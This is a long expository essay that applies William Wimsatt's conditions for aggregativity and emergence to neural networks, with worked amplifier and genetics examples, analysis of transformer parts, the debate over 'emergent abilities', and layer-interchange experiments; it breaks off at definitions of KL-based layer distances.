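# Aggregativity and emergence in neural network computation

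## Wimsatt's four conditions and the parts of a neural network

A property of a system is aggregative when it depends on the properties of the system's parts but not on how the parts are organized. The usual example is the mass of a heap of stones, which is the sum of the stones' masses however they are stacked. People have long asked, more loosely, when a whole is "nothing more than the sum of its parts". In *Aggregativity* (1997), the philosopher William Wimsatt made the phrase precise by stating four conditions that an aggregative property must meet. He called a property emergent when it fails one or more of them.

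Whether a behaviour is aggregative matters for artificial neural networks because much of the research that tries to explain them proceeds part by part. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple arithmetical units. A training procedure sets the strength of the connections between the units, so nobody specifies what any particular unit is for. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find this out after training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field's aim as identifying the features, circuits and learned algorithms that give rise to a trained network's behaviour. If a behaviour is aggregative, a full list of what the parts contribute explains it. If it is not, the explanation must also describe how the parts are organized, and how much of the behaviour this organization explains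 is an empirical question.

Wimsatt started from a distinction drawn in 1970 by the theoretical biologist Richard Levins, with whom he taught at the University of Chicago. As Wimsatt recounts in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006), Levins sorted complex systems into three kinds. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as a mean or a variance. The parts may interact, but their interactions make no difference to the problem at hand. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, one can learn everything about each component by studying it alone, but the behaviour of the whole depends on how the components connect. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what the relevant subsystems are. A trained neural network has features of both composed and evolved systems. Engineers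 design its wiring, which looks composed. But training adjusts all the connection strengths together, so the parts develop in relation to one another, and their eventual functions need not match the divisions in the wiring diagram.

### The composition function and the four conditions

Wimsatt's analysis needs a system S, a decomposition of it into parts $s_1, \dots, s_m$, and a composition function, which is an equation that gives the system property P from the properties of the parts:

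$$P(S) = F\big(p(s_1),\, p(s_2),\, \dots,\, p(s_m)\big)$$

Here $p(s_i)$ stands for all the relevant properties of part $s_i$. For the heap of stones, $p(s_i)$ is the mass of one stone and F is addition. Three of the conditions concern operations one could perform on the parts, and the fourth concerns the parts' effects on one another.

The intersubstitution condition requires P to stay the same when someone rearranges the parts, or exchanges some of them for others of the same class. Its algebraic counterpart is commutativity, $F(a,b) = F(b,a)$. In *The Material Mind*, the philosopher Max Kistler gives the example of a gene, whose expression depends on its place downstream of a control sequence in the DNA, so moving it can change what it does. The restriction to the same class matters because exchanging a light stone for a heavy one changes the mass of any heap. A substitute must therefore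 match the original in some respects, and the closer the required match, the easier the condition is to meet. Wimsatt remarks that even the stability of a rock pile meets it if the only substitutes allowed are exact duplicates.

The size-scaling condition requires that adding or removing parts change P only in amount, not in kind. In algebra, this corresponds to recursive generation, where a single rule yields the formula for n + 1 parts from the formula for n. For the mass of a heap of stones, that rule is "add the mass of the new stone", whatever the size of the heap. A stone arch fails the condition because removing one stone makes it collapse.

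The reaggregation condition requires P to stay the same when the system is taken apart and its parts are grouped differently. This corresponds to associativity, $F(F(a,b),c) = F(a,F(b,c))$. The heap has the same mass whether one weighs the stones singly or by the bucket. But where one cuts a capacitor matters a great deal, because randomly cut pieces do not perform like the original.

Finally, the linearity condition requires that the parts not cooperate or inhibit one another in producing P. Wimsatt's example of a failure is hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently when bound together than they would separately. The condition covers only interactions that affect P. Kistler points out that the stones in a heap attract one another by gravity, but the mass of the heap is still aggregative.

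A property can pass several of these tests and still not be aggregative. Kistler mentions the transparency of a quartz crystal, which persists when molecules are swapped or a few are removed, although no single molecule is transparent. Transparency is not aggregative because it depends on how the molecules interact. So an experimenter who rearranges a system's parts or removes a few, and sees no change, has not yet shown that the behaviour is aggregative.

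Wimsatt sees close ties between intersubstitution and reaggregation, and between size scaling and linearity, and he grants that each condition may therefore not be separately necessary. Even so, one condition can hold when another closely tied to it fails. Averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative, since averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 8 gives 4, whereas averaging 0 with 8 and the result with 0 gives 2. Multiplying matrices is associative but in general not commutative. A network built only of linear layers would compute a product of matrices, so merging neighbouring layers into one would not change the output, but swapping two of them usually would.

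### Four amplifiers

Wimsatt's worked example is a chain of amplifiers. An amplifier multiplies a signal by a factor called its gain. Suppose four amplifiers with gains of 2, 3, 5 and 10 are connected in series, so that each one's output is the next one's input. The system property is the total gain, and the composition function is the product of the individual gains: 2 × 3 × 5 × 10 = 300.

Reordering the amplifiers as 10 × 3 × 2 × 5 leaves the total gain at 300. Grouping the amplifiers with gains of 2 and 3, and those with gains of 5 and 10, gives two units with gains of 6 and 50, whose product is also 300. Removing the amplifier with a gain of 5 and reconnecting the chain reduces the total gain to 60, but the chain still amplifies. The total gain therefore meets the intersubstitution, reaggregation and size-scaling conditions.

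Wimsatt counts the linearity condition as met, because for an amplifier the quantity of interest is the exponent. Perceived loudness grows roughly with the logarithm of the signal, and engineers quote gain in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which products turn into sums. In decibels the four amplifiers contribute about 6.0, 9.5, 14.0 and 20.0, the whole chain has about 49.5, and removing any amplifier lowers the total by exactly that amplifier's contribution. The condition seems to fail when gain is measured as a multiple. Removing the amplifier with a gain of 10 then lowers the total of 300 by 270, while removing only the 5, the 3 or the 2 lowers it by 240, 200 or 150 respectively. These losses add up to 860, nearly three times the total gain, as one would expect of parts that cooperate.

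So aggregativity does not require literal addition. Wimsatt allows multiplication, and even logical disjunction ("at least one part has the property"), where the context makes them suitable. Whether the parts count as cooperating can therefore depend on the scale of measurement, and whoever picks the scale should justify the choice. Some later writers are stricter. The philosophers Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, take an aggregate property to be literally a sum, and Kistler distinguishes non-emergent properties by the linear form of their composition law. On that stricter reading, the amplifier chain's raw gain of 300 would count as emergent but the same gain expressed as 49.5 decibels would not, which is an odd result.

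The calculation also assumed that all the amplifiers are connected in series. Suppose instead that the signal goes to the 2 and the 3 in parallel, their outputs add, and the sum goes to the 5 and the 10, also in parallel, whose outputs add in turn. The total gain is then (2 + 3) × (5 + 10) = 75. Swapping the 3 and the 5 changes it to (2 + 5) × (3 + 10) = 91, but swapping the 2 and the 3, or the whole first pair and the whole second pair, leaves it at 75. Wimsatt observes that the parts of such networks fall into classes, determined by the wiring, within which swaps do not change the gain. Someone who had never seen the circuit diagram could therefore work out some of it from a record of which swaps changed the gain.

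Even when real amplifiers are connected in series, their order can matter, because they are linear only over a limited range. Suppose one amplifier has a gain of 2 and a maximum output of 5 volts, and another has a gain of 10 and a maximum output of 100 volts. An input of 0.1 volt produces 2 volts in either order. An input of 1 volt produces 20 volts if the amplifier with the lower gain comes first, but only 5 volts if it comes second, because it then receives 10 volts and reaches its maximum output. A test that used only faint signals would therefore miss the effect of order. Neural networks contain non-linear units by design, so the results of a similar test on them can also depend on the inputs the experimenter chooses.

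### Mass, volume and critical mass

Wimsatt went through a range of properties and judged each against the four conditions. The table gives some of his verdicts.

| Property of the whole | Intersubstitution | Size scaling | Reaggregation | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volume | for some decompositions | yes | yes | no |
| Critical mass | yes, at constant shape and density | no | yes | no |
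| Stability of a rock pile | only with exact duplicates | no | no | no |
| Gain of ideal amplifiers in series | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gain of non-linear amplifiers in series | no | yes | probably not | yes |
| Frequency of gametes, with genes as the parts | no | no | no | yes |
| Frequency of gametes, with chromosomes as the parts | yes | no | no | yes |

Mass is the only natural property in the table that meets all four conditions. Wimsatt connects this with the conservation laws of physics. The totals for mass-energy, momentum and net charge are the same however one divides a system into parts, and he thinks this is true of little else. Even mass is not exactly additive, though. Kistler notes that a solid body has slightly less mass than its atoms would have separately, because binding them together releases energy, and energy has mass. The difference is far too small to detect by weighing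 a stone, but for a helium nucleus it is about 0.75 per cent of the mass of the separate protons and neutrons. The totals match once one counts the energy released, which is why the conserved quantity is mass-energy and not mass alone.

Volume often adds up nearly as mass does, but there are exceptions. Salt and water take up less room as a solution than they did apart, and sand poured over pebbles settles into the gaps between them. Critical mass, the amount of fissionable material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, departs further from aggregativity. Two lumps that each hold two-thirds of the critical mass do not sustain a chain reaction when far apart, but pressing them together into one compact lump starts one. The increase in material produces a difference in kind, which violates the size-scaling condition. It does so because neutrons from one region split atoms in another, which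 violates the linearity condition.

The two rows on gametes concern the same biological quantity under different decompositions. A gamete is an egg or sperm cell, and it carries one chromosome from each of the parent's pairs. Suppose two genes sit close together on one chromosome and each comes in two versions, A or a and B or b. In one population, half the chromosomes carry A with B and half carry a with b. In another, all four combinations are equally common. Each version of each gene has a frequency of one half in both populations, so multiplying gene frequencies predicts that a quarter of the gametes will carry A with B. This is correct for the second population, but in the first the true figure is close to a half because neighbouring genes are usually inherited together. Counting chromosomes instead of genes avoids this mistake because the larger units already contain some of the organization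 that the smaller ones leave out. The genome itself is no simpler under this decomposition.

For Wimsatt, then, calling a property aggregative makes no sense without specifying the parts. A property is fully aggregative only if it meets the conditions under every physically possible decomposition, which he calls an almost impossibly strong demand. In practice, people look for a decomposition under which the conditions hold as nearly as possible, because such parts allow simpler theories with fewer exceptions. Wimsatt considers this a sensible way to search, but he objects when a scientist who has found a productive set of parts concludes that the system is "nothing but" those parts and that questions about anything else matter less.

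A property can also meet the conditions to different degrees. If it has a numerical value, we can set a tolerance and check whether the value stays within it when we swap, remove or regroup parts. Reordering a chain of real amplifiers might change its gain by less than 1 per cent for one range of signals and by a factor of four for another. Craver, in *Levels*, describes a spectrum from pure aggregates to highly organized mechanisms. In the brain, he places the flow of ions across a cell membrane nearer the aggregative end, while the formation of grid cells, which help an animal keep track of where it is, requires precise organization among many cells. Almost every system property is emergent by Wimsatt's standard, so the label is not very informative unless we also say which conditions fail, by how much, and for which parts.

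### Emergence that a mechanism can explain

An electronic oscillator is Wimsatt's favourite case of emergence without mystery. Connect an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor in a closed loop with a voltage source, in the right way, and the current swings back and forth at a regular rate. None of the components does anything of the kind alone. The behaviour depends on the connections, so it is emergent. Yet a textbook theory derives it from the components and the way they connect. With inductance L, capacitance C and little resistance, the frequency is close to

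$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}$$

so that a coil of 1 millihenry and a capacitor of 1 microfarad give about 5,000 swings per second.

Wimsatt calls an explanation reductive if it accounts for a property of the whole through the properties of the parts and the interactions among them. The oscillator has a complete explanation of this kind. Emergence in his sense is therefore compatible with reduction. Scientists typically find emergence when they explain a system by its mechanism, and Wimsatt expects them to find more of it as their models improve, since early models tend to leave the interactions out.

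An older tradition meant something much stronger by emergence. The philosopher C. D. Broad held in 1925 that the characteristic properties of some wholes cannot be deduced, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* calls such views strong emergence when they conflict with the thesis that physical facts fix everything else. Povich and Craver distinguish three senses. Organizational emergence is Wimsatt's notion. Two toothpicks have it when one rests across the other and together they can catapult a raisin. Epistemic emergence is a failure of prediction, which may come from ignorance alone. Ontic emergence would mean that no account of the parts, their activities and their organization suffices to explain the whole, however much anyone knew.

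Ontic emergence is implausible in a neural network's computation, because every output follows by arithmetic from the input and the connection strengths. Epistemic emergence is common, since nobody can predict what a large network will do by reading its billions of numbers. Machine-learning researchers also speak of "emergent abilities" when a skill appears abruptly as models grow, but this is a claim about model size rather than the organization of parts within a model. Wimsatt concedes that critics might call his notion very weak, but it has the advantage that someone with access to the parts can test for it.

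A positive result also would not count against mechanistic interpretability as its practitioners describe it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, adopts the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism, which says that a mechanism performs its function because of its parts, their operations and their organization. A positive result would threaten only explanations that describe the parts and their operations but not their organization.

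### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but it illustrates the kinds and numbers of parts a transformer can have.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The program then looks up a vector for each token, a list of 768 numbers, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Each position now has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Twelve layers act on it one after another. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it.

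Each layer works in two stages. The first consists of twelve attention heads, for a total of 144 across all layers. Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a "query" vector from the residual stream and compares it with a "key" vector at that position and at every earlier one. Positions with better matches get more weight, and the weights sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream. Given the text "The capital of France is", a head at the last word might put most of its weight on "France" and move information about the country to the last position.

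The second stage, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Each layer's MLP has 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864 in the model. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a non-linear function, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative values close to zero. The result scales the neuron's fixed output vector. The MLP then sums the scaled vectors and adds the total to the residual stream.

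Leaving out some constant terms, the vector at the end of the last layer is therefore a long sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\right)$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector, $a_{\ell,h}$ is what head h in layer ℓ adds, and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP in layer ℓ adds. This looks a lot like a heap of stones, though Wimsatt warns against reading aggregativity off the form of an equation, and here each later term depends on the earlier ones.

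The program turns the final vector into a prediction by rescaling it and multiplying it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its logit. The program then converts the logits into probabilities, making each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. If "Paris" has a logit 2 higher than "Lyon", the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability. As with raw gain and decibels, parts can appear to combine differently on the two scales. Adding 2 to the logit of "Paris" without changing the others raises its probability from 10 to about 45 per cent in one context and from 90 to about 98.5 per cent in another.

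Most experiments on these parts rely on ablation, which means removing a part or replacing its output with something neutral. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces this method to the interventionist view of causation, on which one learns what a part of a mechanism contributes by altering that part and watching how the phenomenon changes. In a transformer, the experimenter can set a head's output to zero or replace it with the head's average output over many texts. Using the average is often less disruptive, because later layers were trained with the head's usual output present, and removing it may disrupt them in ways unrelated to the task. Ablating parts separately and then together tests linearity directly. Suppose that ablating either of two heads alone lowers the logit of "Paris" by 1, and that ablating both lowers it by 5. The separate effects account for 2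 of those 5 units. The other 3 come from the interaction between the heads, which must be zero to meet the linearity condition.

Layers, heads and neurons are the parts that engineers design. Researchers also work with features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. A feature often takes the form of a direction in the space of activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs. For instance, a network might represent that a passage is in French by how far the residual stream points along one particular direction. Engineers don't build these directions in, so researchers have to find them after training. A feature may draw on many neurons, each of which may also serve other features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes how best to divide networks into parts as a core open problem, because neurons, parameters and attention heads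 often fail to match functional roles. Researchers still dispute how often single neurons do match. In the genetic example, the chromosome was a better unit than the gene for predicting gametes, and biologists could see chromosomes under a microscope. In a trained network, the units that would make a behaviour most nearly aggregative may not correspond to any of the parts that engineers designed.

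## Choosing the behaviour to measure and the parts to test

Whether a network is aggregative depends on the property, the decomposition and the set of inputs one chooses. Wimsatt's conditions apply to one property of a system under one way of dividing it, and a network has many properties and can be divided in many ways. Its computation also differs from input to input, so the conditions may hold for some inputs but not others.

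The choice of parts matters when predicting the frequencies of gametes. Multiplying gene frequencies gives the wrong answer when neighbouring genes are inherited together. But paired chromosomes exchange segments in each generation, which slowly breaks up these combinations. If the exchanges separate two genes 1 per cent of the time, the error shrinks by 1 per cent per generation and takes about 69 generations to halve. Eventually the gene-by-gene calculation becomes accurate, although the gene frequencies have not changed.

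Wimsatt calls chromosomes more aggregative than genes, but not fully aggregative. Multiplying chromosome frequencies also gives wrong answers if certain chromosomes tend to occur together in the same individuals, as they might after two populations merge. Under random mating, this error halves every generation, shrinking much faster than the error for neighbouring genes. The same biological quantity can therefore come close to meeting the conditions for aggregativity or fall far short of them, depending on the units and the population's recent history.

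### Four ways to score an answer

Suppose the behaviour of interest is that a language model correctly completes "The capital of France is". An experimenter could record the logit of "Paris", its probability, its log probability, or whether the model's answer was right.

The logit is the output measure closest to the sum in the residual stream. With the final rescaling held fixed, the terms that heads and MLPs write into the stream also add up in the logit. A single logit means little by itself, because adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits, such as "Paris" minus "Lyon", avoids this problem.

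The log-probability of token i depends on its own logit $z_i$ and on the logits of every other token in the vocabulary:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Adding 2 to the logit of "Paris" raises its log-probability by 1.5 if its initial probability was 10 per cent, but by only 0.09 if it was 90 per cent. If the model always outputs its top-scoring token, the first change may turn a wrong answer into a right one, while the second cannot change the answer, which was already right. The same change in the logit can therefore have a large effect on log-probability or accuracy in one context and little or no effect in another.

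Longer answers widen the gap between the scales. For example, a model might have the same chance of getting each token of a ten-token answer right, independently of the others. Exact-match accuracy counts the answer as correct only if all ten tokens are.

| Chance of getting each token right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Log-probability of the whole answer | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
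| 0.80 | 2 | −2.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | −1.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

The exact-match rate is the per-token chance raised to the tenth power. The log-probability is ten times the logarithm of that chance, so the tokens' contributions add up. This is the relation between raw gain and decibels again. But the sum is over tokens of the answer, not parts of the network, so it doesn't show whether the attention heads contribute independently to any one token.

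Real tokens are not independent. For a single question, the log-probabilities still add exactly if one calculates each token's probability given the correct tokens before it. But across many questions, average per-token accuracy does not determine the exact-match rate. Suppose each answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets every token right on half the questions and has a 0.80 chance of getting each token right on the other half. Its average per-token accuracy is 0.90, but its exact-match rate is 0.55, not the 0.35 obtained by raising 0.90 to the tenth power.

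Exact match also hides differences among weak models. A model with a 0.60 chance of getting each token right has an exact-match rate of 0.6 per cent, so it will score zero on a 100-question test more often than not. A model with a 0.30 chance per token will almost certainly score zero. When both score zero, the test shows no difference between them.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply. One was a test of whether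 a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. PaLM, a model of broadly the same design with 540 billion parameters, later succeeded.

Some of the best-known cases come from arithmetic. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. As a rough calculation, if every answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, the per-digit accuracies would be the cube roots of these scores, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93, which look much more like steady improvement.

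Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument in general form and tested it. They had four models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of token changes needed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, were right more often than chance.

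Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match can hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because abilities also appeared abruptly on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a model to get a long string of tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the usual multiple-choice score also has a threshold, since a model gets 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps on such tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or this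 multiple-choice score.

I would not conclude from this that sudden change never happens.

Wei and colleagues also pointed out that the gradual gains in probability, though visible in hindsight, did not let them predict the model size at which a score would rise sharply. Someone who needs a correct sum also has good reason to care about exact match.

The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) answers the objection about metrics by using only continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary statistics in a model's output. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same point in training, which shows that abrupt change need not come from a threshold in the scoring. But the study tracked small models during training, so it does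 not settle whether scoring caused the jumps with model size that started the dispute. Krakauer and colleagues object to the term "emergence" because they do not think abrupt gains on a test meet its technical definition.

Whichever side is right, the curves do not test Wimsatt's size-scaling condition, because each point is a separately trained model. The larger model is not the smaller one with parts added. Training set all its connection strengths afresh, usually with more computation and sometimes with different data. The curves are easily mistaken for a test of size scaling because of how both sides describe emergence. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", and Wei and colleagues' broader definition, in which a change in quantity brings a change in quality, sounds like a failure of size scaling. To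 test the condition, an experimenter has to add parts to one trained network, or remove them, and measure the same behaviour before and after.

### The set of inputs

Whether two parts contribute independently can depend on the input. Suppose two attention heads send the numbers x and y to a neuron, which outputs x + y + 1 if that is positive and zero otherwise. On one input the heads send 2 and 3, and the neuron outputs 6. Removing the first head lowers the output by 2, removing the second lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 5, so the heads contribute independently. On another input they send 2 and −4, and the neuron outputs 0. Removing the first head changes nothing and removing the second raises the output to 3, but removing both raises it only to 1, so the effects don't add even though the connections are the same.

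Averaging over many inputs can hide a part's effect, because a part that raises the score on half the texts and lowers it on the other half can appear to do nothing. Ordinary texts also cannot substitute for unusual ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly because models can behave in new and harmful ways in unexpected situations. A test on encyclopedia articles could find that a network's parts contribute independently without examining those situations.

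### Layers, heads, neurons and learned features

Layers are the easiest parts to manipulate. Every layer in GPT-2 small takes in and returns vectors of 768 numbers, so an experimenter can delete a layer or swap two of them and the program will still run. With only twelve layers, trying every pair is also practical. But layers are coarse. Each contains twelve heads and 3,072 neurons, so finding that the model needs layer 7 for French would still leave most of how it processes French unexplained.

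Attention heads divide the network more finely. Only heads move information between positions, so an earlier word can affect a later prediction only through them. This makes them natural parts to test for behaviours such as copying a name. But a head's queries, keys and values all depend on the output of earlier layers, so its contribution on one text may be a poor guide to its contribution on another.

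Neurons are even smaller parts to test. Each neuron writes along a single fixed vector, so an experimenter can also use that vector to steer a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that this works about as well as trained methods. The non-linear function also acts on each neuron separately, which it does not do for an arbitrary direction in the activations.

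For several years, many researchers preferred learned features. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. To recover the concepts, researchers train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, whose length the researchers choose.

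The autoencoder writes activations as sums because its designers built it to, so additivity at that step is not in itself evidence that the original network is aggregative. The features may also be artefacts. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed a dead salmon apparently responding to human emotions. They note that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random connection strengths, which have learned nothing. Running the same method on such a network is therefore a sensible control.

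It can also be tempting to choose parts so large that the conditions for aggregativity hold almost by default. If the whole network counts as one part, there is nothing to rearrange and no other part for it to interact with. That part still has internal organization, as a chromosome does.

### New evidence that neurons are legible

In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata (2026) estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an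 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might think they were unrelated, whereas Cammarata sees one job that grew in steps. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on such judgements and on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations.

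In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could contribute one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another without ever contributing both at once.

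*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. The number of neurons needed per token can still be large. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity also came from the router, which had sorted the tokens before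 the neurons received them. No outside group has yet tested the 90 per cent figure, but inneratom-ai plans to do so.

The best parts to test may differ across the same network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression is much more necessary in the stream. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons write to a stream of only 768 numbers.

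Legible neurons would be good candidates for testing, but their legibility would not make the network's behaviour aggregative. In Levins's terms, it would make the network look more like a composed system than an evolved one. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This doesn't by itself show that the neurons cooperate, because the result again depends on which property is measured. Suppose the correct token leads its nearest rival by 8 logits, and twenty neurons each contribute 0.5 to the lead. Switching them off one at a time lowers the lead by equal steps, with no interaction, but the answer stays right until the seventeenth neuron is switched off.

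### Relabelling and real rearrangement

Once an experimenter has settled on parts, some ways of rearranging them turn out to change nothing for a trivial reason. Leaving out constant terms, the output of an MLP is

$$m(x) = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(u_i \cdot x)$$

where $u_i$ holds the connection strengths into neuron i, $\phi$ is the non-linear function and $v_i$ is the vector that the neuron writes. If neurons 1 and 2 exchange places and each takes its own u and v along, the sum has the same terms in a different order. The 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small allow so many such reorderings that the number has more than 9,000 digits, and none of them affects any output. This is like moving an amplifier to another spot on the workbench with all its leads still attached. Counting it as a success for the intersubstitution condition would make every network of this type pass.

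A real rearrangement changes which part does what. Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 3 and adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" per unit of activation, while neuron 2 has an activation of 0.5 and subtracts 1 per unit. Together they add 5.5 to the logit. Relabelling the neurons leaves this total unchanged. Exchanging only their output vectors, so that each neuron keeps its activation but takes on the other's effect per unit, changes the total to −2.

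Relabelling also complicates substitution between networks. Two networks trained from different random starting points may contain similar neurons under different numbers, so replacing neuron 17 of one with neuron 17 of the other tests very little unless the two networks' neurons have first been matched by what they do. Attention heads within a layer can be renumbered in the same way, because their outputs are also added together and each head can keep its own weights.

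Moving a part to a different layer is a different test, because the residual stream there has different contents. Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of single neurons between layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Whole layers are a harder case, because each one reads what earlier layers wrote and changes what later layers will read.

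## Rearranging and substituting layers

The layers of a transformer usually share one design and differ only in their weights, so an experimenter can exchange any two and the program will still run. Interchange swaps the positions of two layers, so each runs at the other's depth. Replacement copies one layer's weights over another's, so the first layer runs twice and the second doesn't run at all. Both test Wimsatt's intersubstitution condition, but they can give opposite results.

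In the chain of amplifiers with gains of 2, 3, 5 and 10, swapping the 3 and the 5 leaves the total gain at 300. Overwriting the 3 with a copy of the 5 raises it to 500, and overwriting the 5 with a copy of the 3 lowers it to 180. Whether these changes violate the condition depends on whether a 3 and a 5 belong to the same class, and for trained layers nobody knows the classes in advance. Similarly, the mass of a heap of unlike stones stays the same when two stones are swapped but changes when one is replaced with a copy of another. A large change when one layer overwrites another therefore shows that the two layers do different things, which is compatible with aggregativity, while a large change when they are swapped shows that their order matters, which is incompatible with it.

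### Measuring the change in the output

After either operation, the experimenter compares the model's predictions with the original ones. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token i the probability $p_i$ and the altered model gives it $q_i$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is the average amount by which the alteration lowers a token's log-probability, with tokens sampled from the original model. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. For example, if the original model gives "Paris" 90 per cent and "Lyon" 10 per cent, and the altered model gives them 80 and 20 per cent, the divergence is about 0.037. It is about 0.10 if "Paris" falls to 72 per cent and about 2.6 if "Paris" falls to 4 per cent, with "Lyon" taking the remainder. Calculating the divergence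 requires no answer key, because the altered model is compared with the original.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, averages this quantity over a set of prompts to define a distance between layers i and j for each operation:

$$d_{\text{int}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i\leftrightarrow j})\big]$$

$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j) = \max\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i\leftarrow j})\big],\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{j\leftarrow i})\big]\Big)$$

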